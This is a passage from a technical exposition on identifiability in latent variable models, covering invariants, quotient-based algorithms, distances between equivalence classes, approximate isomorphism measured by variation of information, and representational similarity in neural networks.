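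The mathematics of orbits, residual freedom and discontinuity also carries over from physics, but the reason for choosing a particular group does not. Experiments have established the symmetries of electromagnetism, and any formulation of the theory has to agree with them. Posfai and colleagues note that no experiment requires a sequence model to respect any symmetry, and that the choice of model is subjective. The groups also act differently, since χ can vary from place to place in electromagnetism, while a rotation of the factors in a psychological model applies to all the students at once.

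Some parameter directions look like gauge freedoms, but moving along them changes the predictions slightly. Posfai and colleagues call these sloppy modes. The change is so small that the available data hardly constrain the parameters in those directions. Fixing a sloppy mode by convention, as one would fix a gauge, would throw away a real difference that better data might reveal.

Someone who fixes a gauge in a statistical model has to argue that they have chosen the right symmetry group. In a mixture model, renumbering the components never changes how well the model fits the data, but it leaves the posterior unchanged only if the prior is also unchanged. Suppose a crab expert already knows that one of two subspecies is rarer and has a broader forehead. Jasra and colleagues recommend putting such knowledge into the prior. The two numberings are then no longer equally probable, and the choice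 between them depends partly on facts about the crabs.

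## Can one work with the classes and pick no representative?

A rule that picks one latent variable from each class may have to be discontinuous, and two reasonable rules can give results that look very different. Modellers can often avoid both problems by working with quantities that are the same for every member of a class.

### Quantities that survive relabelling

In factor analysis, rotating or reflecting the factors replaces the matrix of loadings F with FR, where RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The product of F with its own transpose therefore stays the same:

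(FR)(FR)ᵀ = FRRᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ.

The entry in FFᵀ for two different tests is the covariance the model predicts between them. In the earlier example, the loadings were (0.8, 0) for vocabulary and (0.4, 0.6) for arithmetic. When arithmetic came first, they were (0.44, 0.67) for vocabulary and (0.72, 0) for arithmetic. Both versions give 0.64 for vocabulary with itself, 0.52 for arithmetic with itself and 0.32 for the two together.

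A similar invariant for mixture models is the posterior probability, for each pair of data points, that the two belong to the same group. Suppose there are two groups, lying around 0 and 4, and three of the measurements are −0.1, 0.2 and 4.1. Because of label switching, each measurement has a probability of one half of belonging to group 1. But the first two almost certainly share a group, and the third almost certainly belongs to the other one. The matrix of pairwise probabilities contains this information, and renumbering the groups does not change the matrix.

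An invariant can also vary continuously where no choice of representative can. As the last section showed, no continuous rule can choose between the loadings (v₁, v₂) and (−v₁, −v₂) of a single factor. But v₁², v₁v₂ and v₂² are the same for both choices, and a small change in the loadings changes them only slightly. For example, moving from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1) changes only v₁v₂, from 0.01 to −0.01.

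Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, rely on this kind of invariant. In pre-training, a model learns a representation from a large unlabelled dataset. A predictor that uses the representation then learns from a smaller labelled dataset. Suppose the representation of an input x is Ax, and the training loss depends only on dot products between representations. Rotating A leaves the loss unchanged, so the estimate of A need not converge as the amount of data grows. Instead of A, Tinati and Tu study a "descriptor", a quantity that is constant on each orbit and differs between nearby orbits. Here, AᵀA can serve as one. They prove that the descriptor converges, with errors that become approximately Gaussian. If the predictor is fitted by least squares, with ties broken by choosing the smallest weights, every A in an orbit leads to the same predictions.

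### When an invariant misses something

A complete invariant has different values for different classes, so it identifies the class. FFᵀ is complete for a fixed number of factors. If the loadings of each test are drawn as an arrow, the entries of FFᵀ are the dot products of these arrows, which determine their lengths and the angles between them. Two sets of arrows with the same lengths and angles can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

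When the order of two group means doesn't matter, their sum μ₁ + μ₂ is an invariant but not a complete one, because the pairs (0, 4) and (1, 3) both sum to 4. The sum and the product μ₁μ₂ together form a complete invariant. In this example, the products are 0 and 3, which distinguishes the two pairs.

The matrix of shared-group probabilities fully describes a single division of the data into groups, but not a posterior distribution over many divisions. Suppose one analysis of three crabs gives a probability of 1/2 that all three share a group and 1/2 that each is in its own group. Another gives a probability of 1/4 that all three share a group and 1/4 to each of the three ways of separating one crab from the other two. In both analyses, every pair of crabs has a probability of 1/2 of sharing a group, so the matrices are identical even though the posteriors differ. Listing the probability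 of every possible division would distinguish the analyses, but this is impractical for a large sample.

Dewar (2019) discusses a well-known example from physics in *Sophistication about Symmetries*. The electric and magnetic fields form a complete invariant for electromagnetic potentials in ordinary space, but not in a region with a hole. Outside a long coil that carries a steady current, both fields are zero, whatever the strength of the current. But the integral of the vector potential around the coil equals the magnetic flux inside it, and adding the gradient of a function χ cannot change that integral. Two different currents can therefore give the same fields outside the coil but potentials in different orbits. This difference shifts the interference pattern of electrons that pass on either side of the coil. A complete invariant has to include holonomies, which are quantities computed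 from the integrals of the potential around closed loops.

### Distances between latent points

For neural generators, we often have no short list of invariants like FFᵀ. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) shows that we can still compare points in the latent space. The proof builds on the indeterminacy theorem described earlier.

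Training a generator twice usually gives different latent coordinates, and the straight-line distances between them differ too. Syrota and colleagues instead measure distance through the generator f. They take a curve γ between two latent points, apply f to every point on it, and measure the length of the resulting curve in the space of observations. The distance between the latent points is the length of the shortest such curve:

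d(z, z′) = min ∫ |J(γ(t)) γ′(t)| dt,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the minimum is over all latent curves from z to z′.

Suppose the observations lie on an arc of a circle with radius 1, and three of them are at angles of 0, 1 and 3 radians. One model uses the angle itself as its latent, so the three points have latent values of 0, 1 and 3. A second model uses the logarithm of one plus the angle, which gives 0, 0.69 and 1.39. The middle point is twice as far from the third as from the first in the first model, but halfway between them in the second. The distances along the arc are 1 and 2 in both models.

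The general proof follows the same idea. If models a and b make the same predictions, the translation between their latent spaces is T = f_b⁻¹∘f_a. Then f_b(T(γ)) = f_a(γ), so model b maps the translated curve T(γ) to the same curve that model a produces from γ. The length of γ under model a therefore equals the length of T(γ) under model b, and shortest distances are also the same in both models. So are angles and volumes, if they are measured through the generator in the same way.

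Like the indeterminacy theorem, the proof assumes that the generators are injective and have the same range. It also assumes that they are smooth and that their matrix of derivatives has full rank everywhere, so that moving in any latent direction changes the output. The latent space must be compact, which one can ensure by restricting it to a bounded part. Injectivity is the most restrictive assumption in practice, because ordinary neural networks need not be injective.

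Syrota and colleagues also argue that straight-line latent distances are identifiable only if the generator produces a flat surface. Their proof assumes that the straight-line distance equals the distance obtained through the generator, and without this assumption the claim is too strong. In the earlier example of three hospitals with fixed priors, the identity was the only indeterminacy transformation left, so every latent distance is identifiable, however curved the generator's surface is.

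Syrota and colleagues tested the method by training 30 models from different random starting points and comparing the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images. They calculated how much each distance varied across models, relative to its average. The tests used handwritten digits, with an injective generator and two latent dimensions, and photographs of faces, with a generator that might not be injective and 64 latent dimensions. In both cases, the distances measured through the generator varied less than the straight-line distances.

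The null hypothesis was that the new distances vary less, so the reported p-values of 1.00 do not count against them. The t-statistics of −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces strongly favour the new distances, but they probably overstate the evidence because all 100 pairs come from the same 30 models and are not independent.

The new distances still varied somewhat, since retrained models fit the data only about equally well. They are also slow to compute, because each one requires a search for the shortest curve. More importantly, they depend on how one measures distance between observations. Two photographs of the same face in different lighting can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, and the latent distance will reflect this. The distances also do not provide preferred axes, so one cannot use them to determine whether one latent coordinate is independent of another.

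### Distances between classes

Sometimes one wants to compare two whole models, such as the factor solutions of two laboratories. If x and y are lists of numbers that describe the models, and G is the group of relabellings, a natural distance between their classes is

d([x], [y]) = min |x − gy|, over all g in G.

In words, one moves y around its orbit until it is as close as possible to x.

Suppose x = (3, 4), y = (0, 2), and the group consists of rotations of the plane about the origin. The distance between the points is 3.61. Rotating y to (1.2, 1.6), so that it points in the same direction as x, reduces the distance to 3. No rotation can bring them closer, because x is 5 units from the origin and y is 2. Each class is a circle around the origin, and the distance between two classes is the difference between their radii.

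With several points, a single rotation has to fit them all at once. Suppose one model has points at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has both points at (1, 0). All the points are 1 unit from the origin, but the first model's points are at right angles and the second model's coincide. The best rotation turns the second model by 45 degrees, which reduces the distance between the models from 1.41 to 1.08. No rotation reduces it to zero, so the models belong to different classes.

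For this to be a reliable distance, it has to obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y. It does so whenever the group preserves distances. Let g be the transformation that brings y closest to x, and h the one that brings z closest to y. Since gh is also in the group,

d([x], [z]) ≤ |x − ghz| ≤ |x − gy| + |gy − ghz| = |x − gy| + |y − hz| = d([x], [y]) + d([y], [z]).

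The second step is the triangle inequality. The third removes g from both gy and ghz, which doesn't change the distance between them because g preserves distances.

The method can fail for groups that change the distances between points. Suppose the group consists of multiplications by positive numbers, and let x = (1, 0) and y = (2, 2). Rescaling y can bring it within 0.71 of x, but rescaling x can bring it no closer than 2 to y. The computed distance therefore depends on which point one rescales. One remedy is to measure the angle between x and y, which is 45 degrees either way.

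The idea comes from the statistical study of shapes. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) applied it to neural networks and brains. They describe each network by a table of its neurons' responses to a fixed set of inputs. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so one can minimise the distance between two tables over reorderings, or over rotations for a looser comparison. There are 100! orderings of 100 neurons, but standard algorithms find the best ordering or rotation in a time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. To treat networks related by any invertible linear map as equivalent, they first standardise the responses so that only a rotation remains.

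The more freely one can align two networks, the more inputs one needs to estimate the distance between them, because a flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in the sample.

Some older measures of dissimilarity break the triangle inequality. One of them is 1 minus an average correlation, which behaves like 1 minus the cosine of an angle. If three networks lie at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.13 apart, but the outer pair is 0.50 apart. The angle itself satisfies the inequality. Williams and colleagues found that the older measure violated it for 17 of the 1,128 pairs among 48 regions of the mouse brain, and for about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks. These violations can change the results of clustering methods, which often assume that two networks close to a third are also close to each other.

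### Algorithms that ignore movement within a class

Expectation-maximisation is a standard way to fit models with latent variables. For a mixture, it alternates between estimating how likely each data point is to belong to each group and using those probabilities to update the groups. If the true means are 0 and 4, a run that starts from (1, 3) may approach (0, 4), while one from (3, 1) approaches (4, 0). The second result is just as good, but its distance from (0, 4) is 5.66, so the ordinary distance between parameters is a poor measure of the algorithm's progress.

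Mallik (2026), in *Quotient EM under Misspecification*, measures progress by comparing the data distributions that models predict, which are the same for every model in a class. Under suitable conditions, starting from a relabelled model produces the same steps with the labels changed, so the algorithm also defines steps from class to class. The results do not require the model to be correct; if it is wrong, the target is the set of classes whose predictions come closest to the true distribution.

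To calculate how fast the algorithm approaches its target, Mallik uses a local slice, a surface that meets each nearby orbit exactly once. In factor analysis, the models with triangular loadings and a positive diagonal form such a slice. Without a slice, the calculation would include movement along the orbit, where the algorithm never corrects an error because rotating a solution gives another solution. The ordinary distance from a particular solution may therefore never reach zero.

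On the slice, the convergence rate depends on the derivative of one step of the algorithm at the solution. Let ρ be the largest absolute value among the derivative's eigenvalues. If ρ is less than 1 and the algorithm starts close enough to the solution, each step eventually multiplies the error by about ρ. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes about 22 steps when ρ = 0.9 and about 4 when ρ = 0.5.

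A finite sample adds a small error to each step. If every exact step shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a factor γ, and the sampling error per step is at most Δ, then the error after t steps is at most

γᵗ × (initial error) + Δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, the second term can grow to 10Δ. Slow convergence therefore also makes the algorithm more sensitive to sampling error.

A slice is a gauge condition, so this method does choose representatives. But it needs them only near one solution, which avoids the jumps that a rule for all models can require. The guarantee is local for the same reason, so a run that starts far away may not find the best class.

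Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient-Space Diffusion Models*, use the quotient to generate molecules. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Turning or shifting a whole molecule does not change its shape, yet an ordinary diffusion model must learn which way to turn it at each step. Xu and colleagues remove the overall rotation and shift from every step and keep only the change in shape. The network may then predict any overall rotation or shift, because the method discards it.

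In a plane with rotational symmetry, this means moving points only towards or away from the origin. Deleting the sideways steps without a correction would give the wrong distribution, because random sideways steps move points outwards on average. For example, a point 5 units from the origin that takes a sideways step of length 1 ends up 5.10 units away. Xu and colleagues add this outward movement back as a correction, and prove that the corrected process produces the same distribution of shapes as the original.

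Earlier methods, including the one in the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, rotated each target molecule to match the network's input or output, which was meant to simplify training. Xu and colleagues show that this distorts the results, because it changes what the network learns without a matching change in how it generates molecules. Their method did better on both small molecules and proteins. With it, a protein model with 60 million parameters outperformed a version with 200 million.

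### Restating the theory or keeping the representatives

Philosophers of physics have debated whether a theory should mention representatives at all. Dewar distinguishes two ways to remove the differences that a symmetry makes meaningless. Reduction restates the theory using only a complete set of invariants. Sophistication keeps the original description but treats models related by the symmetry as isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure.

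Dewar's simplest example is a world of gloves, each left-handed or right-handed. Swapping the words "left" and "right" throughout makes no difference to the theory.

| Theory | After reduction | After sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves | Which gloves have the same handedness | Two kinds of glove, with no fact about which kind in one world is the "left" kind of another |
| Electrostatics | The electric field | A potential with no preferred zero |
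| Factor analysis | The matrix FFᵀ | Loadings, with all rotated versions counted as the same |

The advantage of reduction is that the theory mentions only invariants, so nobody can mistake an arbitrary label for a fact. But Dewar points out that a reduced theory can be hard to find, because it needs both a complete set of invariants and laws that allow exactly the right combinations of their values. For electromagnetism in regions with holes, the holonomies are a complete set, but it is an open question whether one can write down suitable equations for them.

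A reduced theory may also explain less. In the original theory of gloves, "has the same handedness as" is transitive because of what it means. The reduced theory takes this relation as basic and has to add transitivity as a law, along with the rule that there are at most two kinds of glove. Similarly, an electrostatic field has no circulation because it is the gradient of a potential, and gradients never have any. Without the potential, the absence of circulation becomes an additional law.

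The same difficulty arises in factor analysis. With 100 tests and two factors, F has 200 entries, which can take any values. FFᵀ has 5,050 distinct entries, and a modeller who uses only this matrix has to require that its rank is at most 2 and that it has no negative eigenvalues. Both conditions hold automatically when FFᵀ is computed from an F with two columns.

Sophistication keeps these explanations and is much easier to carry out, since one can just declare that the symmetries preserve all the structure that matters. The obvious objection is that this is too easy, because a theory that still refers to left and right, or to a potential, seems to contain as much as before. Dewar replies that in mathematics, having the same structure means being isomorphic, so changing which models are isomorphic changes the structure. He adds the metaphysical claim that there is no fact about which property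 in one possible world is the same as a given property in another. He concedes that a bare declaration offers limited insight, and that it is better to describe the remaining structure directly, for example by defining a potential with no preferred zero.

The two approaches may differ less than this suggests. For gloves and electrostatics, Dewar proved that the models of the reduced and sophisticated versions correspond, as do the structure-preserving maps between models. He concludes that the two versions describe the same structure but may explain it differently. Bradley and Weatherall (2026), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, go further and deny any important difference between reduction and sophistication when sophistication describes the remaining structure directly. March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, argue that a theory is reduced or sophisticated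 only relative to another theory, given a map between them and a set of symmetries.

For users of latent variable models, the choice is mainly practical. FFᵀ is convenient for checking whether two laboratories have found the same solution, while the loadings are easier to fit and interpret.

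## What if two latent variables are only almost equivalent?

Two laboratories that test different students will estimate slightly different values of FFᵀ, even if the same abilities produce both sets of scores. In practice, modellers therefore usually have to work with latent variables that are almost, but not exactly, equivalent. The classes described so far do not extend easily to this case.

### A distance in bits

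Two latents U and V are approximately isomorphic at tolerance ε when each leaves at most ε bits unknown about the other:

H(U | V) ≤ ε and H(V | U) ≤ ε.

Setting ε = 0 gives exact isomorphism. How strict a given tolerance is depends on how much information the latents carry. The reports of the two friends who each misreport a coin 10% of the time are approximately isomorphic at 0.68 bits, which is a poor match for 1-bit variables but would be an excellent one for 1,000-bit latents.

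Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy in this way in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. In their example, someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Either set of rolls almost determines the bias, rounded to a reasonable precision. The paper leaves open whether low conditional entropy also means that some function of one latent usually equals the other. It does, because the best guess of one latent from the other is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. At 0.1 bits, the guess fails at most 5% of the time. The converse is false, because if V copies U 99% of the time and is otherwise a fresh string of 10,000 random bits, H(V | U) is about 100 bits.

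Adding the two conditional entropies gives a single number, the variation of information:

VI(U, V) = H(U | V) + H(V | U).

It is zero exactly when U and V are isomorphic, and it obeys the triangle inequality. For any third variable W,

H(U | W) ≤ H(U, V | W) = H(V | W) + H(U | V, W) ≤ H(V | W) + H(U | V),

and likewise H(W | U) ≤ H(V | U) + H(W | V). Adding the two lines gives VI(U, W) ≤ VI(U, V) + VI(V, W). Errors therefore add up along a chain, at worst. If each of k steps has a tolerance of ε, the two ends are approximately isomorphic at a tolerance of kε.

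In the sensor example, the single coin A is 1 bit from the pair (A, B), the pair is 1 bit from the first reading X₁, and A is 2 bits from X₁. The distances add up because each variable is a function of the next. Meilă (2005) proved in *Comparing Clusterings* that, up to a constant factor, the variation of information is the only symmetric measure that adds up in this way along the lattice of partitions, weights changes inside a cluster by the cluster's share of the data, and never falls as the number of equal-sized clusters grows. Any measure with these properties must be unbounded. Dividing by the joint entropy H(U, V) gives a distance between 0 and 1, but the distances in the sensor example become 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which no longer add up.

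### A chain of small steps

Let V₀ be a list of 100 independent fair bits. Replace its first bit by a fresh fair bit to get V₁, then replace the second bit as well to get V₂, and so on until V₁₀₀ contains none of the original bits.

| Pair | Unknown about each, given the other | Variation of information |
|---|---|---|
| V₀ and V₁ | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| V₀ and V₂ | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| V₀ and V₅₀ | 50 bits | 100 bits |
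| V₀ and V₁₀₀ | 100 bits | 200 bits |

At a tolerance of 1 bit, each variable is approximately isomorphic to its neighbours, but V₀ and V₂ are not approximately isomorphic to each other. The relation is therefore not transitive, so it does not define equivalence classes or a quotient. We could make it transitive by counting two variables as equivalent whenever a chain of approximate isomorphisms connects them, but this would put all 101 variables in one class, including V₀ and V₁₀₀, which are independent.

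A smaller tolerance breaks this chain, but others remain if every possible variable is a candidate. For example, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and, for each t, define a display that shows V₀ if the number is below t and is blank otherwise. The display is constant at t = 0 and equals V₀ at t = 1. If t rises in a thousand equal steps, less than 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain about either of two neighbouring displays once we know the other. We can make this figure as small as we like by using more steps. The same construction connects any variable of finite entropy to a constant, so forcing approximate equivalence to be transitive puts all such variables in one class at every tolerance above zero.

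A tolerance relation is reflexive and symmetric, but not necessarily transitive. Duncan Luce studied a similar problem for preferences in 1956. A person may be indifferent between drinks with 7 and 8 grams of sugar, and between drinks with 8 and 9, but still prefer 9 grams to 7. Luce called such an ordering a semiorder. For finitely many drinks, we can always give each drink a number so that the person prefers one to another exactly when their numbers differ by more than a fixed threshold. Latent variables have no such single scale in general. For example, A, B and A xor B are all 2 bits from one another, but three points on a line cannot be equally far apart.

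### Four ways to repair the classes

We can cluster the variables instead, but the groups depend on the method. Single linkage merges two groups whenever a member of one is within the tolerance of a member of the other, so it merges the whole chain. A stricter rule requires all members of a group to be within the tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 1 bit, a group in the chain can then have at most two members, and the grouping depends on where we start. Working from V₀ upwards gives {V₀, V₁}, {V₂, V₃} and so on, with V₁₀₀ left over. Working from V₁₀₀ downwards gives {V₁₀₀, V₉₉}, {V₉₈, V₉₇} and so on, with V₀ left over, so the two groupings have no pair in common.

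A modeller can also choose a few reference variables and assign each latent to the nearest one. With a rule for ties, this produces true equivalence classes, because having the same nearest reference is a transitive relation. But the class boundaries are arbitrary. If the references are V₀, V₅₀ and V₁₀₀, then V₂₄ and V₂₆ fall into different classes although they differ by only 2 bits in each direction. V₂₆ and V₇₄ share a class although they differ by 48 bits. This remedy makes most sense when the references matter for another reason, such as other researchers already using them.

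Sometimes the latents under study form well-separated groups. Suppose there is a gap in the distances between them, with none greater than r but at most 2r. If U is within r of V, and V is within r of W, then U is within 2r of W by the triangle inequality, and therefore within r because of the gap. This makes being within r transitive. For example, if all the distances are either below 0.1 bits or above 3 bits, every threshold between these values gives the same classes. However, the gap depends on which latents are in the collection, so adding a new one can fill it.

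If two latent variables are functions of the same finite set of equally likely states, they are either equivalent or separated by a minimum distance. *Towards a generalization of information theory for hierarchical partitions* (2020) uses the fact that two different partitions of n elements have a variation of information of at least 2/n, which is half a bit for four states. Any threshold below 2/n admits only exact isomorphism, so this gap leaves no room for approximation. The gap is also minute in large problems such as the chain, which depends on 200 coins with 2²⁰⁰ possible states.

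The remaining option is to keep the distance and do without classes. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) does this for uncertain clusterings. It summarises a posterior distribution by one central clustering and a ball around it that contains, say, 95% of the probability. The variation of information can serve as the distance. We can compute this summary without deciding whether two nearby clusterings are the same. Keeping the distance seems the best general policy because it discards nothing, though anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer will still have to choose a threshold.

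The choice of distance matters when a clustering is soft, meaning that each data point belongs to each cluster only with some probability. Two independent draws from the same soft clustering can disagree. The two friends' reports can disagree in the same way, and they are 1.36 bits apart even though both friends are equally reliable. Replacing each entropy in the formula H(U) + H(V) − 2I(U; V) with the mutual information between two independent draws of the same variable makes their distance zero. But *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (2024) shows that the new measure violates the triangle inequality, so two clusterings can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. In an example with four data points, a soft clustering is 0.5 bits from each of two hard ones, which are 2 bits from each other.

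### Nearly the same predictions from different latents

Under the conditions of the earlier theorems, models with exactly the same predictions have equivalent latents, but models with nearly the same predictions can have latents that are far from equivalent.

In the earlier example of three types of patient, the canonical form merges the two types with a recovery probability of 0.9. If all three types are equally common, the canonical form has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If one of the two merged types instead has a recovery probability of 0.9001, the canonical form keeps all three types and its entropy is 1.58 bits. The variation of information between the two forms is 0.67 bits, although detecting the difference in their predictions would take an enormous number of patients.

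Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found a similar failure in a family of models that includes many image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Much like the model of Khemakhem and colleagues, each of these models gives every input x a list of numbers f(x), called its embedding, and every label y a list g(y), called its label vector. The probability of y given x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here too, if two models give exactly equal probabilities, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the models have the same number of dimensions and their embeddings and label vectors vary in every direction.

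Nielsen and colleagues first measure how far apart two models' predictions are using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give to an outcome drawn from the first model. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings the models' embeddings close together.

Their construction rearranges the labels. Suppose a classifier has four labels, whose vectors g(y) have length r. The vector for cat points east, dog north, ship west and truck south. The embedding of each image has length 1 and points the same way as its label's vector. A second model swaps dog and ship, both for the label vectors and for the images. Each model gives the correct label a probability of 91% if r = 3 and 99.99% if r = 10. Their probabilities differ only for the wrong labels. For a picture of a cat,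 the first model gives dog a higher probability than ship, and the second does the reverse. As r grows, all the wrong labels become so improbable that the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.19 bits at r = 3 to 0.0007 bits at r = 10.

In the first model, the embeddings of cats and ships point in opposite directions, and any linear map would keep them opposite. In the second model they are at right angles, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's. Yet the two embeddings are isomorphic, since each of the four directions in one model matches exactly one direction in the other. The models are far apart only if we count just linear maps, rather than all one-to-one maps, as relabelling.

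Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models of this kind. As the length of the label vectors rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two embeddings are linear transformations of each other, never exceeded 0.001. Training pushes classifiers towards this regime because confident correct answers reduce the usual loss. If each input has only one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates.

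The KL divergence doesn't reflect the disagreement because it weights each outcome by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that compares log-probabilities without this weighting. For each label, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the label's probability and a reference label's, rescales it by its spread across inputs, and measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies. It also makes the same comparison with inputs and labels exchanged. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. In the simulation, the new distance stayed at about 1.32 throughout.

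The bound is weak for large models because it is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for 1,000 dimensions. The models that Nielsen and colleagues trained on photographs were too far apart for it to apply. These models classified ten kinds of object and had two-dimensional embeddings. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close, and the pair shows only that equally good models can have different embeddings. Rearrangements are probably also more common with ten classes in two dimensions than they would be in hundreds. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks had closer predictions, as measured by the new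 distance, and more similar embeddings.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits. The logits are the products f(x)·g(y), shifted to average zero over the labels. In the example with four labels, this distance rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as r goes from 3 to 10, while the KL divergence falls. A small logit distance guarantees that the embeddings are nearly linear transformations of each other if the logits vary enough in every direction.

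A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only if no label ever has a probability below some τ > 0. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. This bound can be improved by at most logarithmic factors.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher on pictures of birds to recognise 33 classes and 33 visible attributes, such as the colour of the crest. Students trained with the KL divergence did well on the classes, but a linear classifier could predict the attributes from their embeddings barely better than chance. With embeddings from the best students trained on logits, accuracy on the attributes was 17 percentage points below the teacher's. The students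 trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so the others had not fully minimised their own objective. Some of the gap may therefore reflect poor optimisation rather than the choice of distance.

### When small errors stay small

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, define a version of identifiability that allows for error. A representation is ε-nearly identifiable up to a group if, for any two optimal training runs, some transformation in the group brings one representation within ε of the other. They prove this for the inner layers of networks whose outputs are exactly identifiable. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the inner representation is determined up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error proportional to √(2L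 + L²). The error is zero when L = 0 but grows quickly, reaching 0.14 times the constant of proportionality at L = 0.01 and 0.46 times at L = 0.1.

That result still assumes perfect training, but *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) also allows for imperfect training. The paper is about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. A JEPA's encoder learns to give both members of a pair similar representations, without reconstructing the pixels. LeJEPA is a version that also pushes the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, because otherwise the encoder could give every observation the same representation.

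The theorem assumes that the world has n independent standard Gaussian latents and that the representation also has n dimensions. It also assumes that each latent in one member of a pair equals ρ times its value in the other member plus Gaussian noise, so the two values have correlation ρ. Under these conditions, every optimal representation is a rotation or reflection of the true latents.

The proof splits each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ between the members of a pair, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ = 0.9, the quadratic and cubic correlations are 0.81 and 0.73, so any non-linear part makes the pair less similar. Moving a share w of a coordinate's variance from the linear part to the non-linear parts raises the loss by at least 2wρ(1 − ρ).

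This minimum cost is why small errors stay small. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, given the spread of the representation, and let κ measure how far the representation's covariance matrix is from the identity. The total non-linear variance can be at most D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), and for some rotation or reflection Q,

average of |h(z) − Qz|² ≤ D + (κ + D)²,

where h(z) is the representation of an observation with latents z. For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and κ = 0.05, D is 0.05 and the bound is 0.06. The KL divergence offers no such protection, since rearranging the labels of a confident classifier costs almost nothing.

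The bound also prevents the drift seen in the chain of 100 bits, because every well-trained encoder is close to some rotation of the same reference variable, the true latents. With a bound of 0.06, each encoder has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.25, so any two encoders are within 0.49 of each other after a suitable rotation, no matter how many are trained. This is the same kind of distance between orbits as in the last section.

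In simulations that met the conditions, Klindt and colleagues recovered over 99.9% of the variance of latents with up to 2,048 dimensions. The bound held in almost every run, and they attribute the few exceptions to sampling noise. But recovery depends heavily on those conditions. Within their class of worlds, the Gaussian is the only latent distribution for which every optimal representation is linear. They tested this with images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process, a linear map accounted for 95% of the variance. When the arm was carrying out a task, a linear map never accounted for more than half. If the representation has too few dimensions, it captures only some of the latents. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is needed to make δ and κ small.

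Angles and directions wrap around, so they do not fit the Gaussian assumption naturally. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to latents on curved spaces such as spheres, where the Gaussian's special status does not always hold, and recommends matching the shape of the representation to that of the latents. *DSReg* (2026) aims to remove the remaining rotational ambiguity, so that each latent is determined up to order and sign.

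## Are there conditions that leave only one class?

Small errors stay small in LeJEPA because every well-trained encoder is close to the same Gaussian latents. Two other conditions, mediation and redundancy, similarly limit errors without assuming a particular distribution. They concern only how a latent relates to the observables. Any two latents that satisfy both conditions are isomorphic, and any two that nearly satisfy both are approximately isomorphic.

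### Two conditions on a latent

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent as one that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation requires the observables to be independent given the latent, which is the local independence that Bollen preferred to leave optional. Redundancy requires each observable alone to determine the latent, so that H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every Xᵢ.

The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph of it, because any small patch of the frame reveals the colour. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give almost no information about those of a distant one.

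For the two sensors, whose readings are X₁ = (A, B, N₁) and X₂ = (A, B, N₂), the candidates compare as follows:

| Latent | Still shared by the sensors, given the latent | Left unknown about the latent, given X₁ | Left unknown about the latent, given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B) or any relabelling of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First reading X₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
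| Second reading X₂ | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Mediation alone leaves more than one class. Either of the two readings is a mediator, because once we know a reading it cannot vary, so it is independent of the other. But the two readings are not isomorphic, since each has its own noise bit.

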